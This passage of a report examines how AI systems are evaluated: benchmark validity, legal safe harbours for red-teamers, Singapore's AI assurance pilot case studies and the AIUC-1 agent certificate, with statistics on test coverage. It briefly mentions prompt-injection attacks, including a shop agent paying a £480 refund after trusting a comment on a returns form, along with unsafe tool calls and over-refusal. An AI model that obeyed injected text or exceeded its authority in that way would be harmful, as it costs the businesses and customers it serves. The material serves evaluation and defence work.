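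*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of language model benchmarks. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced such benchmarks, found by searching the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. Only some of the benchmarks were about safety. For each one, the reviewers recorded what its creators claimed it measured, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what the creators concluded.

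About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no universally accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so in most papers a reader can't tell whether one model beat another by chance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

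Bean and colleagues also found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their questions from whatever datasets were easily available. This can bias results. For example, mathematics exams that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will do with harder numbers. Attack benchmarks could have the same problem, since the easiest attacks to collect are those that people have already published and developers have trained their models to resist.

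When two reviewers read the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The decimals in the review's percentages therefore deserve little weight. The low use of statistics is probably the most reliable finding, because it is easier to check whether a paper uses statistics than whether a definition is contested.

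Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, choose representative tasks, and test separately for skills that might interfere with the result. These steps would make benchmarks better at measuring what models do. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that even a good benchmark leaves out much of what people want to know. They distinguish a system's immediate outputs (first-order effects), which benchmarks measure, from the longer-term results of people using it (second-order effects).

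At the shop, a first-order test could show how often the agent approves a refund it shouldn't, but not whether the human supervisors stop reading refund requests carefully after six months of good recommendations from the agent. If they do, the same attack success rate will cost the shop more money. The competition had this gap too, because a language model judged whether the agent's reply hid the attack, and nobody tested whether real users would have noticed it.

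Schwartz and colleagues propose more field testing, in which evaluators watch people use a system in its normal setting. Red teamers would look for possible failures, and field tests would show how common those failures are in regular use. Their position paper doesn't report a trial of this approach. Field tests are slow, and the results may apply only to the setting where they were done. Benchmarks are better for choosing between many models quickly, and Schwartz and colleagues don't suggest abandoning them.

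### What academics gain, and what they can't test

Academics build careers on publications, and a paper has to offer something new. A new attack that works better than existing ones is easy to publish, so researchers have a reason to test their own method under favorable conditions. They needn't be dishonest to do this. If a method naturally produces 392 answers, scoring it by the best one may seem obvious. Conferences seem to give researchers less reason to measure what a client would ask about, such as cost. Few of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed gave a cost in money.

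Comparing models has a similar effect, because researchers have to test all 13 in the same artificial scenarios. A penetration tester with ten days at the shop would spend most of that time on the permissions, filters and approval steps that these scenarios leave out.

Publishing data makes mistakes easier to catch. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the harmless requests and rerun the experiments because the original researchers had released their data. The agent competitions are less open. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment and 95 attacks, but they share the full set only with government institutes because it would also help criminals.

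Academics also have trouble getting access. They usually have no contract that authorises their tests, only an ordinary account and the provider's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the consequences. Outsiders can't tell whether a commercial product's refusal came from the model or from a filter, and the company may change the model halfway through a study. To avoid these problems, many researchers study downloadable models, even though closed products may have far more users.

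The terms of service of the leading developers also prohibited much of this research. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Longpre and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the consequences gives researchers a reason to study milder attacks or less important problems. If many do so, the published research understates the most serious risks. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with people who had decided to do such research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave up.

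### Legal protection for independent researchers

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, the promise would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and under the copyright law that bans getting around technical protections. The company would also waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. Someone outside the company should make the final decision on whether a researcher acted in good faith, because otherwise the company could withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

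Researchers would have duties in return, similar to a penetration tester's rules of engagement. They would test only systems the company had put in scope, and avoid disrupting services or invading anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. After that they could normally publish, which a contracted tester often can't.

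The second commitment is a technical safe harbour, meaning that companies would not suspend the accounts of researchers who follow the rules. This is harder to arrange because a company has to decide at once whether to block an account that keeps asking about weapons, while a court can decide long afterwards whether somebody acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies offer a transparent appeal, or that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, though advance approval would help a professor more than it would help the artist.

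No company can promise immunity from criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but much AI safety research isn't security research in the usual sense. Getting a chatbot to encourage self-harm, for example, doesn't involve breaking into a computer system.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support in March 2024. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer offering comprehensive protection. Six of the researchers who made the proposal wrote this brief. They judged companies against that proposal and relied on their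 original paper's review of seven companies.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant it to build on the Justice Department's policy. An organisation that adopts the safe harbour agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, make limited exceptions to its terms of service and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. HackerOne lists well-known customers, including Anthropic, in its announcement, but does not say that any of them had adopted the new terms.

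Two months later, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting ways to misuse its products, even when the problem isn't a security vulnerability. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, the program covers cases in which an attacker's text takes over an agent. The Gray Swan participants were looking for the same kind of flaw.

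A bounty program can still restrict what researchers publish. OpenAI selects the applicants for its separate bounty on biological risks and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to defend when a finding might help somebody make a weapon, but it leaves these researchers in much the same position as contracted testers, whose client can keep the results private.

HackerOne's safe harbour also covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the kitchen equipment shop adopted it, an academic could test the refund agent without fear that the shop would sue, but the developer that rents out the model could still close the academic's account.

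## Testing applications already in use: Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Companies volunteered to have their products tested in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, whereas academics often have to test products without help from the companies that own them. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 firms that specialise in testing it, and the findings came out in May.

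Most of the applications were office tools that summarised documents, answered questions from an organisation's files or extracted facts from reports. Only three used a language model to direct an agent. Sixteen of the 17 were already live, though seven of these were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve were for staff, and the other five served customers or the public. Twelve of the 17 kept a person in the loop, such as an employee who checks a draft before sending it.

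The organisations in the pilot cared more about whether their applications did the job properly than about whether someone could make them misbehave, which is what security firms mostly test. Testers checked accuracy, completeness or consistency in 15 of the 17 cases, and security in only three.

### The ground rules

The foundation set five rules. An application had to use at least one language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound. It had to be live or being prepared to go live, so demonstrations didn't qualify. The tests had to be technical, which ruled out reviews of policies and paperwork. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application. The tester also had to examine the application, not just the model inside it.

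That last rule was the reason for the pilot. Most AI testing work focuses on models, but a hospital or a bank needs to know whether a complete product is reliable enough for a particular job, since a mistake that hardly matters on a staff helpdesk can be serious in a clinic.

Some participants found the rule hard to follow. AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025) describes tests of a research assistant at an unnamed wealth manager. For privacy reasons, the tester, LatticeFlow AI, did not analyse the company's prompts or documents. It supplied its own data and concentrated on the general-purpose model underlying the product. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) describes the accounting firm PwC's tests of a chatbot that helps staff at the Singaporean bank UOB search company reports. PwC tested a mock-up in a sandbox, using questions that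 resembled the bank's real ones because the real ones were confidential.

Both pairs had good reasons for this, but neither tested the product that staff were using. PwC acknowledges that its results are only a proxy for the live chatbot's performance.

### Risks, metrics, data and evaluators

The AI Verify Foundation divides test design into four choices: which risks to test, how to measure them, which inputs to give the application, and who or what judges the output.

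The deployers (the organisations that ran the applications) named the risks that mattered to them. They then picked a subset to test in the time available, so some risks they considered a high priority went untested. After accuracy, the most common choices were compliance with rules specific to the application and the safety of its content, with nine cases each.

UOB and PwC, for example, considered testing for bias and transparency but left both out. They reasoned that staff review every answer before using it and can look up the original documents, which holds only as long as staff keep checking. An assessor under the accountants' standard could have added tests, but the pilot's testers worked within the deployer's list of risks. They turned that list into metrics, usually with help from the deployer's experts.

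Metrics with the same name can measure different things. A test of "faithfulness" may require that the source document support each statement, or only that the document not contradict it. If a fund report doesn't mention fees and a chatbot says the fee is 1%, the answer fails the first test but passes the second. Changi Airport, whose chatbot answers travellers' questions, chose to measure excessive caution as the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered.

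Testers used four kinds of test data, often in combination:

| Test data | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: plausible requests, including rare ones | 10 | Guardrails AI invented types of airport visitor and generated their questions |
| A fixed set made for one application | 9 | SoftServe used a hospital's old medical reports |
| Red teaming | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal confidential designs and other intellectual property |
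| Benchmarks | 5 | Parasoft checked AI-rewritten code against standard security rules |

Ready-made benchmarks came last because they can't measure most of what the deployers wanted to know. No public benchmark contains the right answers to questions about one company's internal documents. Testers used benchmarks for problems that are much the same everywhere, such as abusive language or insecure code.

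LatticeFlow also found serious flaws in public benchmarks and often had to repair them before use. It checked them for duplicate questions, wrong answers and overlap with a model's training data. It blames academics for caring more about new ideas than about quality control, which fits the findings of Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks. But LatticeFlow sells its own tests, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Some of the public benchmarks it used, such as those for bias, didn't directly reflect how the wealth manager would use its assistant.

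### Standard Chartered's email tool

Standard Chartered built a tool that drafts emails for relationship managers, the employees who look after wealthy clients. It combines a client's data and investment preferences with an algorithm's recommendations and the bank's view of the markets. The manager reviews each draft. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) explains how PwC tested the tool.

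PwC and the bank chose two of nine risk categories: breaches of the bank's internal policies and damage to its reputation. Financial loss and breaches of industry regulations, such as mis-selling, were outside the main scope. The tests could therefore show that an email followed the bank's own rules without showing that the investment it promoted suited the client.

The bank supplied 20 made-up client profiles, with two draft emails for each, and the instructions it had given the model. It then worked with PwC to create more samples, including unusual cases. PwC measured:

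- Accuracy: how often a draft contained a hallucination (a statement with no basis in the input data) or contradicted the data.
- Completeness, coherence, engagement and compliance: the percentage of relevant requirements that a draft met, such as avoiding words that promise a return.
- Robustness: how similar the drafts were when the tool ran several times on the same data.

For robustness, a model turned each draft into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its content. PwC then compared the vectors of two drafts, A and B:

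> Cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that the drafts have similar content, but they can all be wrong, since a tool can make the same mistake every time.

PwC took its list of requirements from the bank's instructions to the model. This is a good way to check whether the model follows those instructions, but it can't reveal a missing one. If the bank forgot to forbid a risky phrase, PwC's checklist would omit it too.

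A language model scored the drafts against the checklist, and human experts scored some of the drafts on the same measures to check whether the model's scores were reliable. The bank spent about 100 hours on the work and PwC about 520, while the fees for running language models were a few hundred dollars.

The scores are confidential. The published account doesn't give the hallucination rate, the compliance score, the final number of drafts or how often the experts agreed with the judge. It also reports no change to the tool, only that the findings would guide its development. PwC's *Building trust in AI* (2025) later described the findings as published in a report, but readers can see only the method and some general lessons.

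The first 40 drafts alone would have supported only a weak conclusion. Even if none had contained a particular fault, the tool could still have been producing that fault in up to about 7% of its emails, at the usual 95% confidence level. The extra samples would have lowered this limit, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

The bank also ran the tool itself and passed the drafts to PwC. Nothing suggests that the bank left any out, but an assessor giving an assurance opinion would need a way to check. The case study warns readers not to rely on it for any purpose beyond the pilot, and PwC and the bank accept no liability for it. Despite the pilot's name, this was closer to a private test for a client than to assurance in the accountants' sense.

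### Changi General Hospital's report summaries

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) covers a tool at one of Singapore's large public hospitals. The tool reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on the tissue samples, and extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps (growths in the bowel that can become cancerous). It then recommends how the hospital should follow up, based on American guidelines.

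The hospital hoped to use the tool widely without having a person check every summary, so it needed an automatic check it could trust. It had been using an off-the-shelf score for summary quality, but such scores may give every fact equal weight. A summary with seven of the eight facts right would then get 87.5%, even if the mistake was the number of polyps and led to the wrong advice.

SoftServe, a software consultancy, kept the hospital's score for comparison and added several more detailed tests:

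1. The hospital changed its instructions slightly so that the tool also produced the eight facts in a format that a program could read.
2. SoftServe compared these facts with a "gold standard" from the hospital's experts.
3. It wrote the guidelines as rules in a computer program and used them to check the tool's recommendation.
4. It looked for contradictions. For example, if the tool found no adenomas, a common type of polyp, it shouldn't give a size for the largest one.

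The test set was about 100 anonymised reports from the hospital's records. The whole exercise took around 30 hours, about a twentieth of the time spent on Standard Chartered's tool.

These scores are also confidential, but SoftServe said the tool sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose a guideline calls for an early return visit if a patient has either one large polyp or at least five small ones. If a patient has both kinds, a tool that finds the large polyp but miscounts the small ones will still give the right advice. It may give the wrong advice to a patient who has only small ones. Testing the facts separately reveals the miscount even when the recommendation is right.

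SoftServe also reports that extracting one fact at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight at once, as the hospital's tool did. This result is harder to interpret because the case study gives two accounts of the gold standard. It first says that the hospital's staff and experts compiled the gold standard by hand, but later describes those facts as the product of one-at-a-time extraction. According to the foundation's main report, a language model extracted facts as part of the evaluation. If a model helped to produce the gold standard, the comparison favoured one-at-a-time extraction. The computer program also had gaps, because SoftServe had not written rules for some of the rare cases.

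SoftServe warned that 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones. If the tool had made the right recommendation for 95 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run accuracy would have run from about 89% to 98%. A hospital that wants to stop checking summaries by hand needs to know whether the tool makes mistakes for two or 11 patients in every 100.

The hospital reports making only one change, the new output format, which it needed for the test. SoftServe suggested several others, such as showing the source text for each fact and sending uncertain cases to a person. The case study doesn't say whether the hospital adopted them.

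Other participants did report changes. The wealth manager added information about each document and its validity to its collection, so that staff could check the assistant's answers more easily. In Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*, the company behind an investment research assistant says that about 200 tests helped it adjust the assistant's search and prompts. These are the participants' own accounts, and an outsider can't tell how much the products improved.

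### Language models as judges

The AI Verify Foundation found that people and language models each judged answers in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases. Its text gives 14 for the models and 13 for the people, but its table reverses these figures. Testers usually combined human and model judgments because experts are slow and expensive, while a model can score thousands of answers overnight.

At UOB, PwC's judge first used a language model to split each of the chatbot's answers into separate statements, then searched the original company report for passages relevant to each one. If a passage disagreed with the statement, the judge recorded a contradiction, for example if the report gave a 4% fall in emissions and the chatbot gave 14%. If the search found nothing relevant, the judge recorded a hallucination, so it would wrongly flag a true statement if the search missed the right passage.

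People find such errors by scoring a sample of the same answers and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. They then rewrite the judge's instructions where the two differ. Shahul E.S., of the evaluation company Ragas, advises reviewers to write down a reason for each verdict, because the judge's designers can learn little from a bare "fail".

PwC lists other weaknesses. A judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and it may favour answers from a model in its own family. PwC says it hasn't seen this favouritism in its own assessments, but gives no data. It also doesn't report how often people and the judge agreed in either of its two case studies. Even a high rate wouldn't guarantee that the judge compares systems correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that a judge can be equally accurate overall on two systems and still distort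 the comparison between them.

Some tests didn't need a judge because fixed rules could check the answers. SoftServe's program used such rules, as did PwC for UOB's yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Rules cost little to run, produce the same result every time and are easy to explain to a manager. They work only when the correct answer has a definite form, which is why SoftServe needed the eight facts in a fixed format.

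A reliable judge can still produce a misleading score. AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) describes tests of a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency. The testing firm, AIDX, used about 500 benchmark cases and 700 generated ones, and scored answers from 1 to 5. One sample question was how to get drunk quickly and cheaply. Declining and suggesting professional help would score 5, and giving full instructions would score 1.

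AIDX warned that even an overall score of 4.9 could conceal critical risks. If 486 of 500 answers scored 5, two scored 4 and 12 scored 1, the lowest possible score, the simple average would be exactly 4.9. AIDX weighted its categories, which complicates the calculation but doesn't remove the problem. The count of 1s would be more useful to the agency than the average, but the published account gives neither.

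### Problems with data and access

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Few deployers had enough historical records, and privacy rules restricted those that existed. Generated data was easier to get, but AIDX found that its artificial attacks often didn't resemble what real users would ask. AIDX tested a customer service chatbot in Malaysia for the company Fourtitude, and those tests also had to reflect local religious and racial sensitivities. Fourtitude supplied examples and AIDX generated more from them, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025).

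Five pairs had technical problems with access. AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025) describes a connection that allowed only about 1,000 translations an hour and became unstable during long tests. At UOB, the chatbot shared its infrastructure with other applications, and the bank worried that automated tests would slow those applications, so someone had to copy each prompt into the chatbot by hand and record the answer.

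Another five reported problems with confidentiality, privacy or security. Most testers had their own software, which was hard to install inside a client's network within a few months. LatticeFlow installed its software after passing the wealth manager's security checks. At Standard Chartered, legal and risk reviews took considerable time before testing could start. These delays left the testers less time to run tests, and most ran only a few hundred.

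A few hundred tests can find common faults but will usually miss rare ones. With 300 independent tests, the chance of seeing at least one example of a fault is about 95% if it affects 1% of answers, but only 3% if it affects 0.01%. The pilot's report contains a mistake on this point. In a guest article, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, says that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a 0.01% fault with 99.99% confidence. The actual chance is:

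> 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. Two firms, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens or hundreds of thousands of tests, but testing at that scale is practical only when both writing the questions and grading the answers can be automated.

### How much the pilot proves

The participants volunteered, and companies that expect embarrassing results are probably less likely to do so. About half of the participants were based in Singapore. Even if all the results were public, readers could learn little from them about how reliable generative AI is in business generally, partly because a hallucination rate for emails, a count of misread polyps and a safety score out of five can't be combined into an overall measure.

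The foundation also had an interest in the pilot's success. Two of its stated aims were to help establish a market for outside assurance and to improve testing software, including its own product, Moonshot. The testing firms got publicity and a chance to find clients. The pilot's report recommends specialist testers, but it was written partly by parties that stood to gain from that recommendation. The pilot also had no comparison group, so it can't show that outside testers found more than the deployers' own staff would have found in the same number of hours.

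Neither IMDA nor the foundation asked to see the test results. That may have made it easier for banks and hospitals to join, but the organisers had to draw their lessons from watching the work and listening to the participants. They couldn't check whether the methods they recommended had found the most serious faults.

The pilot is better evidence about how testing is done in practice. It shows that an outside firm can often test a live application in 50 to 100 hours of combined work over two to four weeks, though some cases took hundreds of hours. The accounts of what went wrong are also fairly credible, because a testing firm gains little by admitting that it never tested the live product.

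### The Starter Kit and the sandbox

When the pilot ended, IMDA opened a consultation on a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. The first version covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. It left out compliance with rules specific to one application, although nine of the 17 deployers had tested for that. General guidance can't list every bank's internal policies, so a company that tests only the kit's four risks may miss the risk its regulator cares about most.

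The pilot became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This total appears to be the original 17 plus 13 new ones. The testers now use the Starter Kit as a guide. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*, about a tool medical students use to practise talking to patients, lists the tested risks as the kit's four plus bias.

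The new applications include an accounting product that uses autonomous agents, a chatbot that offers children emotional support, and a Thai bank group's chatbot for staff who mix Thai and English. Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS returned for a second round, each with a different tester. They presumably found the first round useful, but the foundation's announcement includes only the number of applications, industries and countries, without figures for faults found or fixed.

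Participants in the pilot had asked for an accreditation scheme, and on 18 May 2026 Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. It is meant to recognise competent testing firms and define good testing. The British government had decided eight months earlier that its market was too immature to benefit fully from accrediting firms. The foundation names six companies as interested in Singapore's scheme, including PwC and AIDX, and all six have tested applications in the pilot or the sandbox.

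Some participants had also wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. The pilot couldn't show how much testers' results would differ, because most applications had only one tester, and the two firms that tested Changi Airport's chatbot did different jobs, one attacking it and the other simulating ordinary visitors. The accreditation programme could measure this by giving the same application to two firms and comparing their reports.

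## A certificate for AI agents tied to insurance: AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, in 2025. Meeting the standard leads to a certificate, which can help a company buy insurance against its agents' mistakes. Singapore's pilot, by contrast, tested applications without passing or failing them.

Fortune (2025) described the founders' plan to offer a standard, audits and insurance together, with premiums that depend on how safe the agent is. The insurance could pay for the damage if an AI sales agent leaks customers' details or a finance assistant misquotes tax rules, which ordinary business insurance may not cover. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), some policies now exclude losses from AI, while others don't mention AI and cover those losses only by implication.

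AIUC argues that this implied cover is a serious problem. According to a report it wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, summarised in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in policies of this kind. Some people in the industry think such warnings are exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

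### What the standard requires

An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a particular agent and the system around it, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the current text. (The Board is an international body that monitors the financial system.) There are 51 requirements in six groups:

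| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Test resistance to prompt injection at least every quarter |
| Safety | 12 | Have a third party test for harmful answers at least every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from making unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Write a plan for wrong answers that cost customers money |
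| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent in cyber attacks |

Each requirement has one or more controls. Limebear counts 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, his guide for the voice AI company ElevenLabs.

Some controls require only a written policy and a record of approvals as evidence, while others require system settings, activity logs or test results. AIUC gives the example of an agent that tries to pay an unauthorised refund. The client would show how the system checks each tool call, what limits it puts on transactions, and what it records when the agent uses a tool. Testers would then try to make the agent act outside its authority.

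At the kitchen equipment shop, an auditor working from this list would have asked to see the £100 limit in the refund tool and found that the tool had no such limit.

For other risks, the standard accepts much weaker evidence. The main control against helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon is test results from the model's developer, which a company that rents the model can pass along without testing anything itself. Some requirements that sound basic are optional, such as flagging high-risk answers for human review and giving users a way to stop the agent, so two certified agents may have quite different protections.

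The requirements also set no maximum failure rate. The client must have a third party test for hallucinations every three months, and must keep the results and track the repairs, but the requirements don't specify whether one hallucination in 100 answers is acceptable. AIUC may apply its own pass marks when it tests, but a buyer can't learn them from the requirements.

### From scoping to the quarterly retest

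Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the process from the auditor's side. He is a manager at the audit firm Schellman. Combined with AIUC's own account, the steps are:

1. Scoping. The client chooses an agent to certify. Sigman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most freedom to act, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. The agent's abilities help determine which requirements apply, so a voice agent faces tests that a text agent doesn't.
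2. Gap assessment. AIUC works through the client's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures with the client to find what is missing.
3. Repair. The client fills the gaps, with help from AIUC. This may mean rewriting a policy or changing the agent.
4. Adversarial testing. AIUC attacks the live system and looks for hallucinations, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful answers.
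5. Audit. An auditor whom AIUC has accredited examines the evidence for each control and writes a report.
6. Certificate. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate, which lasts 12 months.
7. Retests. AIUC tests the agent again every quarter, and an auditor repeats the full audit after a year.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. BSI, Britain's national standards body, offers the same audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation. Sensiba says auditors must examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

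Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor does, but AIUC and Schellman both say that AIUC issues it. The auditor therefore has less power than its title suggests, since it reports on the controls while AIUC runs the attacks and decides the outcome.

For guidance on what a scope should contain, AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a useful list. An assessment of an agent should define:

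- the model and its version, with its instructions and filters
- the documents it can search and what it remembers
- its tools, accounts and permissions
- any other agents it works with
- the points at which a person must approve an action
- its limits on money, time and volume
- the monitoring, the live environment and the outside companies involved

AIUC wrote this advice for financial institutions and their assessors, not as a rule for its own certificates, but it is a good way to judge them. AIUC also advises institutions to reassess an agent when any of these things changes significantly. With quarterly tests, a certified agent could run on a new model for nearly three months before AIUC attacks it again. The standard does require someone at the client to approve and record such a change.

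### UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs

Three well-known companies, UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs, hold certificates. UiPath sells software for building and running agents that automate office work. Intercom has a customer service agent called Fin. ElevenLabs runs a platform on which other companies build agents that talk to their customers.

| Company | Agent in scope | Tests reported | Public results |
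|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath | Not named in the public registry | More than 2,000 scenarios | None in the registry |
| Intercom | Fin | More than 1,000 scenarios | None in the announcement |
| ElevenLabs | "ElevenLabs Agents" | 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories | A statement that the tests confirmed robustness |

UiPath's public entry is the least informative. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) describes AIUC-1 as a certificate for "a specific AI system or product" but doesn't name the system or product certified. It gives the version of the standard, 1.0, and a date in February. The figure of 2,000 scenarios comes second-hand from a reference page, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*.

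Intercom links its certificate to a specific product, Fin. Its figure of "more than a thousand" scenarios appears in a general description of what certified companies go through, so it may not be the number of tests run on Fin. Intercom refers customers to its online Trust Center for documents.

ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests, but the scope of its certification is the hardest to understand. It says its platform runs more than three million voice agents. A property agency and a bank could each build one with different instructions, data and tools, and the tests can't have covered every combination. ElevenLabs offers customers a separate certification for their own agents, and says the platform's safeguards take them up to 75% of the way there. Limebear reports that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering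 time setting up the tests.

The remaining 25% presumably includes much of what makes each agent different, such as the tools it can call and the records it can read. A company that rents an ElevenLabs agent can't assume the platform's certificate covers those parts. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show whether a particular use of the product is properly set up.

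None of the three companies' announcements or entries gives a failure rate. Limebear says its process produces pass and fail rates for each risk category, and clients receive a report with a full breakdown of results. A serious buyer can ask for this report, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else must rely on the number of tests, which measures the testers' work rather than the agent's performance.

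### What a clean result on 5,000 tests would prove

The best result an agent could get is no failures at all. If an agent fails at an unknown rate p, and the tests are independent and random, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

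> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 5,000 tests, the formula gives 0.06%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so 0.06% is called the 95% upper bound. The bound would be 0.3% for 1,000 clean tests and 0.15% for 2,000.

Even a bound of 0.06% allows many failures on a large platform. If three million agents each had one conversation a day, up to 1,800 conversations could go wrong daily without contradicting the test results.

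The bound is also weaker for any single kind of failure. If ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each category had about 417. No failures in one category, such as data leaks, would then give a bound of about 0.7%, 14 times the bound for all the tests together.

ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but it doesn't claim that they passed every test, so AIUC may have considered some number of failures acceptable. With 50 failures, for example, the measured failure rate would be about 0.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.1%.

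### Why the bound does not carry over to real use

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the agent will face. AIUC instead uses hand-picked attack scenarios modeled on past AI failures. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it means the formula can't estimate from the test results how often the agent will fail in use.

Most customers never attack the agent. They ask about deliveries, change their minds and mumble. A shop's agent might withstand all 5,000 attacks and still give the wrong returns deadline whenever someone mentions a gift receipt. If one customer in 200 mentions a gift receipt, the agent fails in 0.5% of its conversations, more than eight times the supposed upper bound. Testing with attacks can also overstate the failure rate. An agent that falls for 5% of the attacks may almost never fail in practice, because hardly anybody tries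 them.

Attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. An attacker who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly and may tell others. The £480 refund at the kitchen shop worked because the agent trusted a comment on a returns form. If none of the 5,000 scenarios contains a returns form, the agent can pass them all and still fail nearly every time against anyone who knows the trick.

Because prepared scenarios stay the same, they also don't capture how attackers learn from their failures. In the tests by Perplexity's researchers, attacks succeeded far more often when an AI attacker could revise the ones that had failed. AIUC's testers may also adapt their attacks, but the companies report only the number of tests.

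The tests may also not be independent, because testers can quickly produce thousands of scenarios by rewording a smaller number of ideas. If 5,000 tests consist of 100 attacks in 50 wordings each, and an agent tends to respond the same way to all 50, the tests provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones. The bound is then about 3%. None of the public accounts includes the number of different attacks in its totals.

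Test results also depend on when the client repairs its agent, which it does before the tests and may do again afterwards. If 5,000 scenarios produce 20 failures and the client fixes those 20, a repeat of the same scenarios may produce none. The formula does not apply to the repeat, because the client has already used those scenarios to fix the agent. The first run's failure rate of 0.4% may be a better guide to how the agent would handle 5,000 new scenarios of the same kind, unless the client fixed the underlying causes as well as the 20 examples.

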